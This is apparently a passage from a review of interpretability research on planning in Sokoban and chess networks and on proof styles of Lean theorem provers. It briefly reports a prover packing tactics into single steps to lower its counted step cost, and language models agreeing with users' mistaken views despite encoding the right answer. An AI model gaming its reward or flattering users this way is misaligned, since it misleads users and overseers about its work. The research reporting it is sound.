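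Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To find plans, they trained a probe to predict from the activations at each square whether a box will ever leave that square, and in which direction. A second probe did the same for the agent's own path. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

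The routes also changed in ways that look like evaluation. In some puzzles, the agent's early plan was to push a box along a blocked route, but it switched to a longer route before it got there. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps, the plans they read became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, they built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. These are the shares of puzzles that the agent then solved by the long route:

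| Layer changed | Agent's route | Same, random directions | Box's route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions were the same size as the real ones. Their results varied widely, so the real directions' lead is clearer in some columns than in others. Still, after the change the agent carried out a different plan that the researchers had chosen, rather than just playing worse.

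These puzzles were easy and made by hand. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used hard puzzles from a standard collection. Its probe for box moves predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% counting any new direction that didn't get the box stuck. Changing them with the probe for the agent's own path had much less effect, so the network seems to plan mainly around the boxes.

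The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points of reward with every step. Its plans are unusually poor when it starts a circle and improve faster than usual during it. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent apparently learned to circle because this allows more computation before a push that can't be undone.

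### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

A probe shows that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how, based on the network's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, 59 of which hold parts of planned paths. In a "box right" grid, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right.

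The plan starts with high numbers next to the boxes and targets. Learned weights then copy each high number to the next square in the same direction, so paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Other weights let a path turn when it can't go straight on. At a wall the numbers become negative, and the same weights spread the negative numbers back along the path, erasing it and leaving room for another route. If two routes leave the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

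Several predictions of this account held up. When the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path grids cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 grids. Erasing only 37 path grids, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3%. After the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4 to keep long paths stable, the agent solved a 40 × 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 ones.

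Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The 2024 study defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. It found no sign of this, though with low confidence. The mechanism in the 2025 study comes closer, because partial routes compete and bad ones disappear. But the numbers in the path grids do not measure reward, and nothing in them corresponds to the 0.1 points the agent loses with each step. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because it connects first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer one.

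The evidence for this agent is more complete than the evidence for Leela. Researchers can read the agent's whole plan, but in chess they can read only a few squares of one line. They can replace the plan and watch the agent follow the new one, whereas most of the interventions on Leela only made the right move less likely. They can also describe, from the weights, how the plan grows and changes, and they found the same main mechanisms in four other networks with the same design.

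The Sokoban network's planning is easier to interpret than Leela's, largely because of the game. A Sokoban plan is a set of paths on a grid, and the network stores it on a matching grid. No opponent interferes, so one sequence of pushes is enough. In chess, several pieces may use the same square in different lines of play, and every line depends on the opponent's replies. The Sokoban network is also much smaller, with 1.29 million weights to Leela's 109 million, yet 21 of its 96 grids still have no clear interpretation.

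## When the network finds the right move and plays another

A chess network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of puzzles in which a Leela network ranks the winning move first partway through its computation but ends up choosing another. They ran the network without tree search, as Jenner and colleagues had when they found signs of look-ahead in the same 15-layer transformer.

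### Reading a move from every layer

The main tool is the logit lens. A logit is the raw score a network gives a move before it turns the scores into probabilities. Normally, the policy output calculates these scores only from the last layer's activations. The logit lens instead feeds it the activations from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Repeating this for each layer produces a full set of move probabilities at every layer.

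Leela rescales its activations after each step, so Sandmann and colleagues zero out whatever the skipped layers would add but keep the rescaling. They train nothing new. Other researchers train a separate decoder for each layer to match the network's final output, which would hide the disagreements between earlier layers and the final output that matter here.

In one puzzle that the network solves, the winning move is a knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate. The earliest layers favour captures. After layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), the top move is a queen check that loses the queen for nothing, and after layer 12 it is a quiet rook move with a probability of 52%. The knight sacrifice becomes the top move after layer 13, at 49%, and reaches 88% at the output.

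The researchers also had the layers play each other, with each one always choosing its top move:

| Moves read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the output) | 2268 |

The last three layers add 1,151 points, while the five layers from 6 to 10 add only 89. The network's ranking of moves has almost nothing in common with its final ranking until about layer 12, although the probabilities are about equally concentrated throughout. So the network mostly reorders its moves in the late layers, rather than settling on one early and gradually raising its probability.

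Strong play also seems to depend on late layers in Maia-3, a chess transformer that imitates human players of a chosen rating. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* raised the rating setting from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights. At the higher setting, the attention heads that mattered for a move were deeper on average, by 0.5 to 0.9 layers for forks.

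*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that middle layers may store information in a different format from the one used at the output. The rating of 993 after layer 5 may therefore understate what the network has computed by then. As with probes, what the lens reads at a layer may also differ from what the network uses, according to *PatchLens* (2026).

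### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move ranks highest at some earlier layer but not at the output. In one such puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen on f1 and checkmate on the next move. The sacrifice has a probability of 88.3% after layer 12, 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% at the output. The network instead retreats the queen to c8, a move that has a probability of only 0.07% after layer 12 and leaves Black losing.

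To collect more cases, they filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. They also required the full network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it had to be able to finish the combination. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The filters favour sacrifices, so the first figure overstates how common they are among forgotten puzzles. In an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

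Some forgotten puzzles are less dramatic failures. In one, the probability of a rook sacrifice falls from 88% after layer 10 to 12% at the output, but the move that replaces it keeps the game about level. In another, the network gives the right move a probability of 36.0% and its top choice 36.1%.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rates the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. This comparison evaluates the board after each move has been played. On the puzzle position itself, the value output gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% after the right move. So both the policy and the value output miss the win when given only the puzzle position.

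### Did look-ahead find the solution?

An early layer may rank the right move first for a bad reason. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice on f1, the sacrifice already has the highest probability after layer 0, at 46%. Almost all the remaining probability is on three other captures by the queen, all of which lose. The first layer seems to favour captures by the queen, and one of them happens to be correct. This could happen often, since more than three quarters of the solutions to forgotten puzzles begin with a capture.

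Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found all three signs again. Changing the activations on the third move's square made the right first move less likely. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the one attention link from the third move's square to the first move's square did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. In the queen sacrifice puzzle, cutting that link reduced the right move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

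These results show that look-ahead supports the right move, but not that it caused the move to rank first. A more direct test used the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the right move still ranks first after layer 13. The researchers cut the look-ahead link in two heads, because the second head partly compensates when the link is cut only in the first. The right move then lost first place in 32.2% of the puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they instead cut the strongest other link in each head.

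That is about 1,200 of the 8,648 puzzles. The true number is probably higher, since information about the third move can take other routes. But for many of the rest, a tendency to favor captures and checks could explain the early success just as well.

### The late shift towards safety

Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. The right move ranks first in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles after layer 13 and in 63.4% after the attention part of layer 14. By definition, it ranks first in none of them at the output. So the final feed-forward part causes much of the forgetting, and the attention part just before it may even help.

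To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured which chess concepts each layer's moves tend to improve. They used the handwritten scores from Stockfish 8, including king safety and threats. For a concept c, a position s and a layer ℓ, the concept preference is

Δc_ℓ = sum over all legal moves m of π_ℓ(m) · (c(s after m) − c(s))

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the lens reads for move m at that layer. Suppose there are three legal moves, which change the player's king safety by +10, 0 and −40 hundredths of a pawn. If a layer gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its preference for king safety is 6 + 0 − 4 = 2. If a later layer gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, it is 8 + 0 − 2 = 6. The later layer puts more weight on moves that protect the king.

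On average, across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers shift towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Since these are ordinary game positions, the shift is general and not specific to puzzles.

The next step was to push against this habit. The researchers calculated how small changes to the activations after a given layer would alter the final concept preference, and averaged the answer over positions and squares. This gives one direction u, scaled to length 1. Steering adds it to the activations h on every square:

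h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · u

A negative α reduces the concept's influence on the network. The researchers tried values of α between −1.5 and 1.5, chose the one that worked best on half of the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, and tested it on the other half. They did this for 200 random splits.

The best result came from reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 with α = −0.5, a large change that adds a vector half as long as the activations. This raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. On the full 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it. Random directions had a much smaller effect.

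Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned habits of safe play override solutions that the network has computed. Steering does show that these directions affect the choice of move, but it also seems to make the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles. It might therefore bring back a sacrifice even if something other than caution had suppressed it. In the unfiltered set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Of the 519 puzzles it solved in total, roughly 280 were forgotten puzzles and 240 were ones that no layer had solved, so nearly half of the gain came from puzzles with no earlier solution to restore.

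The "safety" directions might simply make the network play more captures and checks. The researchers tested this by measuring how well each concept separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that separate them better tend to steer better, with correlations of about 0.4. But three of the four safety concepts steer better than this relation predicts, so the type of move does not fully explain their effect.

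There is also some evidence that steering acts specifically on the final override. Steering at layer 2 works almost as well as at layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that it recovers, the right move's probability through the middle layers stays close to what it is without steering, and about three quarters of the improvement appears only in the last layer.

### Why training did not remove the error

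Leela's policy learns to predict the visit counts of a search, so the search might have taught the network to avoid these sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues checked by running the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned from nearly perfect targets.

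They probably never came up. The network uses the same weights for every position, and in most positions a move that gives away the queen is a blunder. A late layer that makes such moves less likely can therefore improve the predictions overall and still be wrong in the rare position where the sacrifice wins. The comparison between layers supports this. The layer at which the network stops solving the forgotten puzzles also adds about 600 Elo points. The policy after layer 13 is closer to the training target than the final policy on 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but on only 7.3% of the solved ones.

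The training target is correct, but training rewards the network for being right on average over the positions it sees. Whether this is a failure of the network or of its training is partly a question of wording. More positions of this kind in the training games would probably help, but the researchers did not test this.

The full engine usually corrects the mistake because its search reaches the position after the sacrifice, where the value output recognises the win. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine with its normal policy and with the policy read after layer 13. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which it played the right first move:

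| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The result in the first row is partly true by definition, since the normal policy gets every forgotten puzzle wrong. The later rows show how a low starting probability hurts the search, which builds up visits to the right move more slowly. On the solved puzzles the normal policy does better, but its advantage is small after 8 positions, when the layer 13 policy already finds 98.6% of the solutions.

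In 49 forgotten puzzles, even the training search chose another move over the right one. In most of these, the value output rated the position after the right move as losing, so the search soon stopped exploring that move.

### Replacing a layer with readable parts

The steering experiments change a whole layer in one broad direction, so they can't show which pieces of information led to a particular mistake. To work at a finer scale, Lin and colleagues trained substitutes for the two parts of every layer in a newer and larger Leela network. These substitutes are made of units that are easier to interpret than single neurons.

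A transcoder stands in for the feed-forward part. It takes the 1,024 activations x on a square and computes

z = the 30 largest entries of (W_E x + b_E), with all other entries set to zero

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

where ŷ should match what the original part would have produced. The list z has 16,384 entries, called features. Because only 30 can be active on a square at once, each tends to respond to something fairly specific.

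The attention part gets a substitute called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes. Each Lorsa feature carries a single number from square to square:

activation on square i = sum over all squares j of A(i, j) · v(j)

Here v(j) is the number the feature takes from square j, and A(i, j) is the attention weight from square i to square j. If a feature is active on h7 and most of the sum comes from a bishop on d3, the feature may represent the bishop's control of h7. An ordinary attention head mixes many such signals.

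Chess players found these features much more consistent than neurons, as described earlier, and Lin and colleagues checked some of them against explicit rules. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active:

| What the rule describes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
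| The square where the network's top move ends | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The square where the network's top move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| A square that an enemy rook covers along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook could give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |

When the feature for the starting square is active, it is usually on such a square, but it is inactive on more than 98% of such squares. Its rule is therefore too broad, and something else must determine when it activates. Lin and colleagues list rules for 21 of the network's roughly 490,000 features, and describe these as a selection of interpretable ones. The list shows that interpretable features exist, but not what share of the network is interpretable.

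The substitutes are also imperfect copies. They account for more than 60% of the variation in the original parts' output, which leaves a sizeable remainder at some layers. This is less of a problem for the experiments, because Lin and colleagues change features inside the original network. Any effect they measure on a move is therefore real, but the list of features may be missing an important cause.

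Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on Maia-3 and found features for forks and pins that were most active on the squares involved. This kind of decomposition has now produced interpretable features in more than one chess network.

### A mate in one in second place

Lin and colleagues' network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, but it fails in the position from the previous section where White can checkmate by taking on h7 with the queen. It gives that move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to taking a knight on g7 with a pawn. A queen capture on d7 gets 26.1%.

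The network has the information it needs. Three Lorsa features carry the information that White's bishop on d3 controls h7, where it protects the queen. When the researchers cut the links between those two squares, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.4%. The earlier test on h7 showed that the network also represents the fact that Black's rook does not defend that square.

White's own pawn on g2 holds the mating move back, even though it plays no part in the mate. When the researchers took the pawn off the board, the mating move rose to 91.7%. When they left the pawn there and removed only the single first-layer feature that marks it, the move rose to 90.6%, almost as much.

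They attribute this to the network giving too much weight to defence. The g2 pawn protects White's queen on h3 and shields White's king. With the pawn in place, the network treats the position as secure and chooses a more conservative move. Removing the pawn feature reduced the activity of a later feature linked to queen exchanges by 37%. That later feature tends to be more active when the player's own queen is protected.

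The evidence for the later steps of this explanation is much weaker than for the first. When the researchers suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, the mating move gained only 3.6 percentage points. When they copied a feature for threatened checks to g7, to make that square look vulnerable, the pawn capture there lost 3.2 points. Removing the pawn feature had changed the mating move by 62 points, so most of the effect must depend on features that these tests did not isolate. The word "conservative" also doesn't fit the network's choice well, since the move captures a knight with check.

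This may be the same fault that Sandmann and colleagues found, since both studies describe a network that gives too much weight to defence. But they studied different networks, and one position is very little evidence. It would be useful to apply the logit lens to the mate in one, with and without the g2 pawn feature. If the mating move ranks first until the last layer and the feature has its main effect there, the two explanations would be consistent.

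### From a mechanism to a prediction

Finding a mechanism inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. Someone who confirmed that Leela's look-ahead was working on a forgotten puzzle would naturally expect Leela to play the right move, and would be wrong. To predict correctly, they would also need to know what else contributes to the move's score and how strongly. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from a wrong move that the network can't find the right one.

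It is less clear how common such overrides are. Sandmann and colleagues saw forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran the look-ahead and steering tests on only one network. They measured safety with Stockfish's formulas, which score the board after a single move and may not match what the network represents. They also do not describe how the final layer carries out the override.

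Language models sometimes behave in a similar way. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models asked to count the characters in a word can have the right count in their activations and then suppress it, mostly in the feed-forward part of the last layer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examines models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the preference for the correct answer peaked before the last layer and then weakened. It did not weaken in this way in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

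## What a machine-found proof shows about how it was found

A Lean proof completely justifies its conclusion, so anyone can confirm the theorem by running the proof. A chess move comes with no such justification, and one has to search the replies to a sacrifice to find out whether it is sound. But the proof doesn't record how the prover found it, and Lean doesn't need that information to check it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, even if one uses a single good idea and the other works through a thousand cases.

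### An Olympiad inequality in two tactics

Hubert and colleagues print six of AlphaProof's proofs in the supplement to their paper. The shortest solves Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad. Four positive numbers in decreasing order, a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d, add up to 1, and the task is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

The awkward part is that the numbers appear as their own exponents. AlphaProof gets rid of the exponents with the weighted inequality of means. If the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1, and the values p are non-negative, then

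p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · p₃^w₃ · p₄^w₄ ≤ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

With two values and equal weights, this is the familiar fact that √(xy) is at most (x + y)/2. AlphaProof uses a, b, c and d both as the values and as the weights, which works because they add up to 1. The result is

aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d²

When a, b, c and d are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the left side is about 0.28 and the right side is 0.30. The other factor, a + 2b + 3c + 4d, is 2, so the original product is about 0.56 and the new upper bound is 0.60.

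It remains to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1, and AlphaProof leaves that to an automatic solver. With dots in place of the routine arguments and some of the hints, the whole proof is:

```
have' := Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted ...
nlinarith [..., pow_three (a-b), ...]
```

The solver, `nlinarith`, assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a contradiction. It multiplies known facts in pairs to get new ones, adds the fact that squares are never negative, and searches for multipliers that make these facts add up to the impossible statement 0 < 0. The hints in square brackets are extra facts for it to use.

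The hint `pow_three (a-b)` is strange because it is the identity (a − b)³ = (a − b) · ((a − b) · (a − b)), which is true of any two numbers and so adds no information about a and b. It probably helps because `nlinarith` looks for squares in the facts it receives, and this identity contains one. The solver can then multiply (a − b)² by a positive number such as d, which gives terms of degree three like those in the goal. Three more hints apply the same identity to b − c, c − d and 1 − a. A person would normally give the solver the squares directly.

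A student can take one reusable idea from this proof: when numbers that add up to 1 appear as their own exponents, try using them as weights. The proof is no help with the second half, where the coefficients 1, 2, 3 and 4 come in. That half has a short argument by hand. Since the numbers add up to 1, we can replace the 1 on the right with (a + b + c + d)³, which expands to

- the cubes a³ + b³ + c³ + d³,
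- 3 times each square multiplied by each of the other numbers, and
- 6(abc + abd + acd + bcd).

On the left, a² is multiplied by a + 2b + 3c + 4d, which is at most a + 3b + 3c + 3d because d is no larger than b. The ordering gives similar limits for the other squares: b² is multiplied by at most 3a + b + 3c + 3d, and so on. Multiplying each square by its limit and adding the results gives exactly the first two lines of the expansion. The third line is positive, so the left side is strictly smaller. This proof shows how the ordering of the numbers is used, which AlphaProof's proof doesn't show because the solver handles that step internally.

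Lean converts the call to `nlinarith` into a proof term that contains the missing steps, and the kernel checks all of it. But most readers would not learn from a list of multipliers why the inequality holds. The list also would not show why the network wrote those four hints or what else it tried first, and the supplement includes the finished proof but not the search.

One could delete the hints one at a time and rerun Lean, much as Bansal and colleagues' prover does with premises. This would show which hints the proof needs, but not why the network chose them.

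### A page of Lean for one integral

Another proof in the supplement fills most of a page. It solves a Putnam problem from 2016 about a function f with

f(x) + f(1 − 1/x) = arctan x

for every x except 0. The task is to show that the integral of f from 0 to 1 is 3π/8.

The trick is to replace x with 1 − 1/x again and again. After three replacements one is back at x, so there are three equations for three unknown values of f, and solving them gives

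f(x) = ½ · [arctan x − arctan(1 − 1/x) + arctan(1/(1 − x))]

The substitution x → 1 − x and the identity arctan t + arctan(1/t) = π/2 for positive t show that the first and last terms together contribute π/2 to the integral of the bracket and the middle term contributes π/4. The total is 3π/4, and the answer is half of that, 3π/8.

AlphaProof's second tactic contains this formula for f, so a reader who knows to look for the main idea can easily find it. Much of the rest is baffling. The first tactic records that the set of real numbers is nonempty, but the proof later splits on whether that set is empty and rules out the case where it is. Three times it splits on whether some function has an integral, follows the main argument, and only later rules out the case where the function has none. One variable is named `and`. The name `hf` first refers to the equation for f and later to an unrelated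 fact about arctangents.

Some of the length of AlphaProof's proof comes from Lean, which requires a proof that each integral exists and separate treatment of the points where a formula divides by zero. A contestant would cover most of this in a sentence. But AlphaProof's proof also checks that the real numbers exist, which Lean does not require.

A third proof also uses a familiar idea in a form that is hard to recognise. It shows that for any five points on a sphere, some half of the sphere, including its edge, contains at least four. People usually draw a great circle through two of the points and observe that at least two of the other three lie on the same side. AlphaProof builds a matrix from one point, the negative of another and a row of zeros. Its determinant is zero, so some non-zero vector is perpendicular to both points. The plane perpendicular to that vector meets the sphere in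 a great circle through the two points, and the proof then checks on which side of the plane the other three lie. The proof also establishes that a matrix of all zeros has determinant zero, but apparently never uses this.

### Tricks and grinds at the 2024 Olympiad

The blog Lemmata compared AlphaProof's 2024 Olympiad proofs with human solutions, and found one that was close to them and one that was not.

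Problem 2 asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n. The only answer is a = b = 1. The key is the number ab + 1, which divides both expressions for arbitrarily large values of n and so must divide the constant divisor. It therefore divides both expressions for *every* large n, which is impossible unless a and b are both 1. AlphaProof's proof follows nearly the same route as one of the official solutions. Its one conceptual oddity is that it derives what would follow if ab + 1 divided the constant divisor before showing that it does.

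Problem 6, the hardest in the competition, concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs. Human solvers start by proving general facts, such as that the function never takes the same value twice. As far as Lemmata could tell, AlphaProof proved nothing general about the function. It repeatedly applied the equations to particular expressions and worked through a very long list of cases.

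Lemmata suggests that the reward may be responsible. The reward depends only on whether a proof succeeds, so if long case checks are easier to find than conceptual arguments, training does not push the program toward anything else. This is plausible, but a single hard problem can't establish it, and the same training also produced a proof of Problem 2 that is close to the official one. Better evidence about reward and style comes from a prover whose developers recorded what its tactics looked like at different stages.

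### Fewer tactics, but bigger ones

AlphaProof receives the same penalty for each tactic, however much the tactic contains. In the proof of the 2020 inequality, the first tactic calls another solver, `linarith`, five times within its arguments, and these calls add no further penalty.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, trained a much smaller prover, Reaper-1, with the same kind of cost. They compared three versions of it on 151 miniF2F problems that all three could solve:

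| | Before reinforcement learning | After four stages | After five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Tactic names per step | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.80 |
| Steps that apply one tactic to every goal left by another | 2.9% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Median characters per step | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Median time for Lean to run a step | 12.0 ms | 15.2 ms | 43.2 ms |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough count of the tactics in a proof, which falls from about 30 to 15 over the first four stages and then hardly changes. So the early training shortened the proofs, while the last stage mostly put the same number of tactics into half as many steps.

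The last stage also favoured packing several tactics into one step. Partway through, it began keeping at most two successful proofs of each theorem for training, choosing those with the lowest cost. A proof that put three tactics into one step was therefore more likely to be kept than the same proof with the tactics in separate steps.

Wang and colleagues also think, partly from individual examples, that the prover learned to organise its proofs around useful intermediate results. The two explanations are compatible, since stating an intermediate result and proving it within the same step is a good way to save steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the prover increasingly exploits constructions that lower the number of steps counted without reducing the computation, and suggest that future rewards could be based on running time or the length of the text.

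Provers that write a whole proof at once tend instead to make it too long. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) compared successful machine proofs with the existing Lean proofs of the same results, after removing comments. The median machine proof was about 16 times as long for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 7.8 times for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and 3.6 times for a version of Kimina-Prover. The people who wrote the existing proofs probably tried to make them compact, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 16.

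*When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) prints two proofs that if n leaves remainder 5 on division by 7, then 5n leaves remainder 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, proves it with the single word `omega`, which calls a solver for whole-number arithmetic. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B restates the goal four times, each nested inside the previous one, and restates the assumption four times too. The one useful step, in the middle of the proof, is that 5n has the same remainder as 5 times the remainder of n. Since n leaves remainder 5, 5n has the same remainder as 25, which is 4. The long proof is tedious, but a beginner would learn more from it than from `omega`.

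### Solve rates and step counts as clues

A prover's estimates and scores may reveal something about its strategy even if its finished proofs don't. One could read AlphaProof's value, its estimate of how many steps remain, after every tactic in a proof. If the value fell from twelve to one after the prover applied the inequality of means, the drop would identify that step as the breakthrough but wouldn't explain what the network recognised in the new state.

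The value estimates may also matter less than one would expect. When Wang and colleagues fixed them all at zero, the final Reaper-1 solved 193 problems rather than 195. For the problems both versions solved, the average proof length grew only from 16.5 to 17.4 steps. Most of that prover's skill seems to lie in which tactics the policy suggests.

*LeanProgress* (2025) trained a separate model to predict the number of remaining steps, and its predictions were more accurate when it was given the earlier tactics as well as the current proof state. The earlier tactics are logically irrelevant, because the state contains everything that remains to be proved, but they may help by revealing the habits of whoever is writing the proof. The number of remaining steps therefore depends on the prover as well as on the mathematics.

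AlphaProof's solve rates by subject offer another clue, especially when one looks at how they respond to more computation:

| Problems | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Training on variants, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 75.7% |
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 20.3% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 64.3% |
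| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 38.9% |

A longer search added nearly 23 points in number theory and almost nothing in linear algebra. One explanation is that in number theory the policy already generates most of the necessary steps, and the search only has to combine them. In linear algebra, the policy may not generate those steps until training on variants changes it. This is a guess from the totals, and the same pattern would appear if the unsolved linear algebra problems were much harder than the rest.

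Hubert and colleagues conclude that AlphaProof has "complex mathematical reasoning strategies". Their evidence is that it solves hard problems and needs less and less search to do so. This shows that the network learned something useful in many situations, but they don't name any strategy or measure how often the program uses one.

### Tactics that a program writes for itself

A prover's strategies are easier to study if it has to record them explicitly. Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman built a program that does this in Peano (2022), an environment for formal proof that allows only finitely many steps at any point. The program practised on beginners' algebra problems from Khan Academy. After solving some, it looked for sequences of steps that recurred in its solutions and turned them into new tactics, which it could then use as single steps.

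To solve x + 3 = 8, a program that knows only the axioms has to subtract 3 from both sides, regroup the left side, work out 3 − 3 and remove the zero. If the same sequence turns up in many solutions, the program can learn it as a single tactic for undoing an addition. Existing reinforcement learning methods failed on the harder problems, but the program solved them all using learned tactics.

Such a tactic meets the definition of a learned strategy unusually well because it recurs across many problems, it came from the program's own experience, and a person can read it. It is also faithful, in that the program carries out those same steps when it uses the tactic. An explanation of AlphaProof's hints could not be faithful in this sense. The tactic does not show why the program chooses it over another in a given problem.

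Some tactics build on others, so they could be put in an order for teaching. The program had seen the problems in random order, but the order it recovered largely matched Khan Academy's, and new programs that trained in the recovered order learned faster. This is a version of the teaching test with a program as the student. But school algebra has many short, standard procedures, and nobody knows how many of AlphaProof's habits could be reduced to procedures as simple as these.

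### Inside the proof networks

Research on the activations of formal provers is thin compared with the work on chess. One of the few studies that changes them is Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*. They started with pairs of prompts for the same proof step, one of which also contained reasoning in ordinary language. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction u for each layer, and while the model writes a proof they add it to the activations v:

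v′ = v + 0.8 · u

Steering improved all three provers on miniF2F. Two improved slightly, from 26.6% to 28.1% and from 28.7% to 32.4%, while InternLM2.5-StepProver rose from 48.2% to 66.4%. The size of this larger gain is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent results for the prover without steering. The 48.2% corresponds to about 117 solved problems, but the paper's breakdown by proof length adds up to 128. With steering, the prover solved 162, so the gain is either 45 problems or 34.

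The choice of layers to steer also made little difference. In a separate comparison, steering the early, middle or late layers led to 49.5%, 50.8% and 51.6% of problems being solved. These differences amount to a few problems, though Kirtania and Iyer take them as a sign that the late layers matter most.

More importantly, u represents a way of writing rather than a mathematical idea. It moves the model towards explaining itself before each step. Similarly, a chess player would learn little about strategy from a direction that made Leela play as if someone had asked it to comment on its moves.

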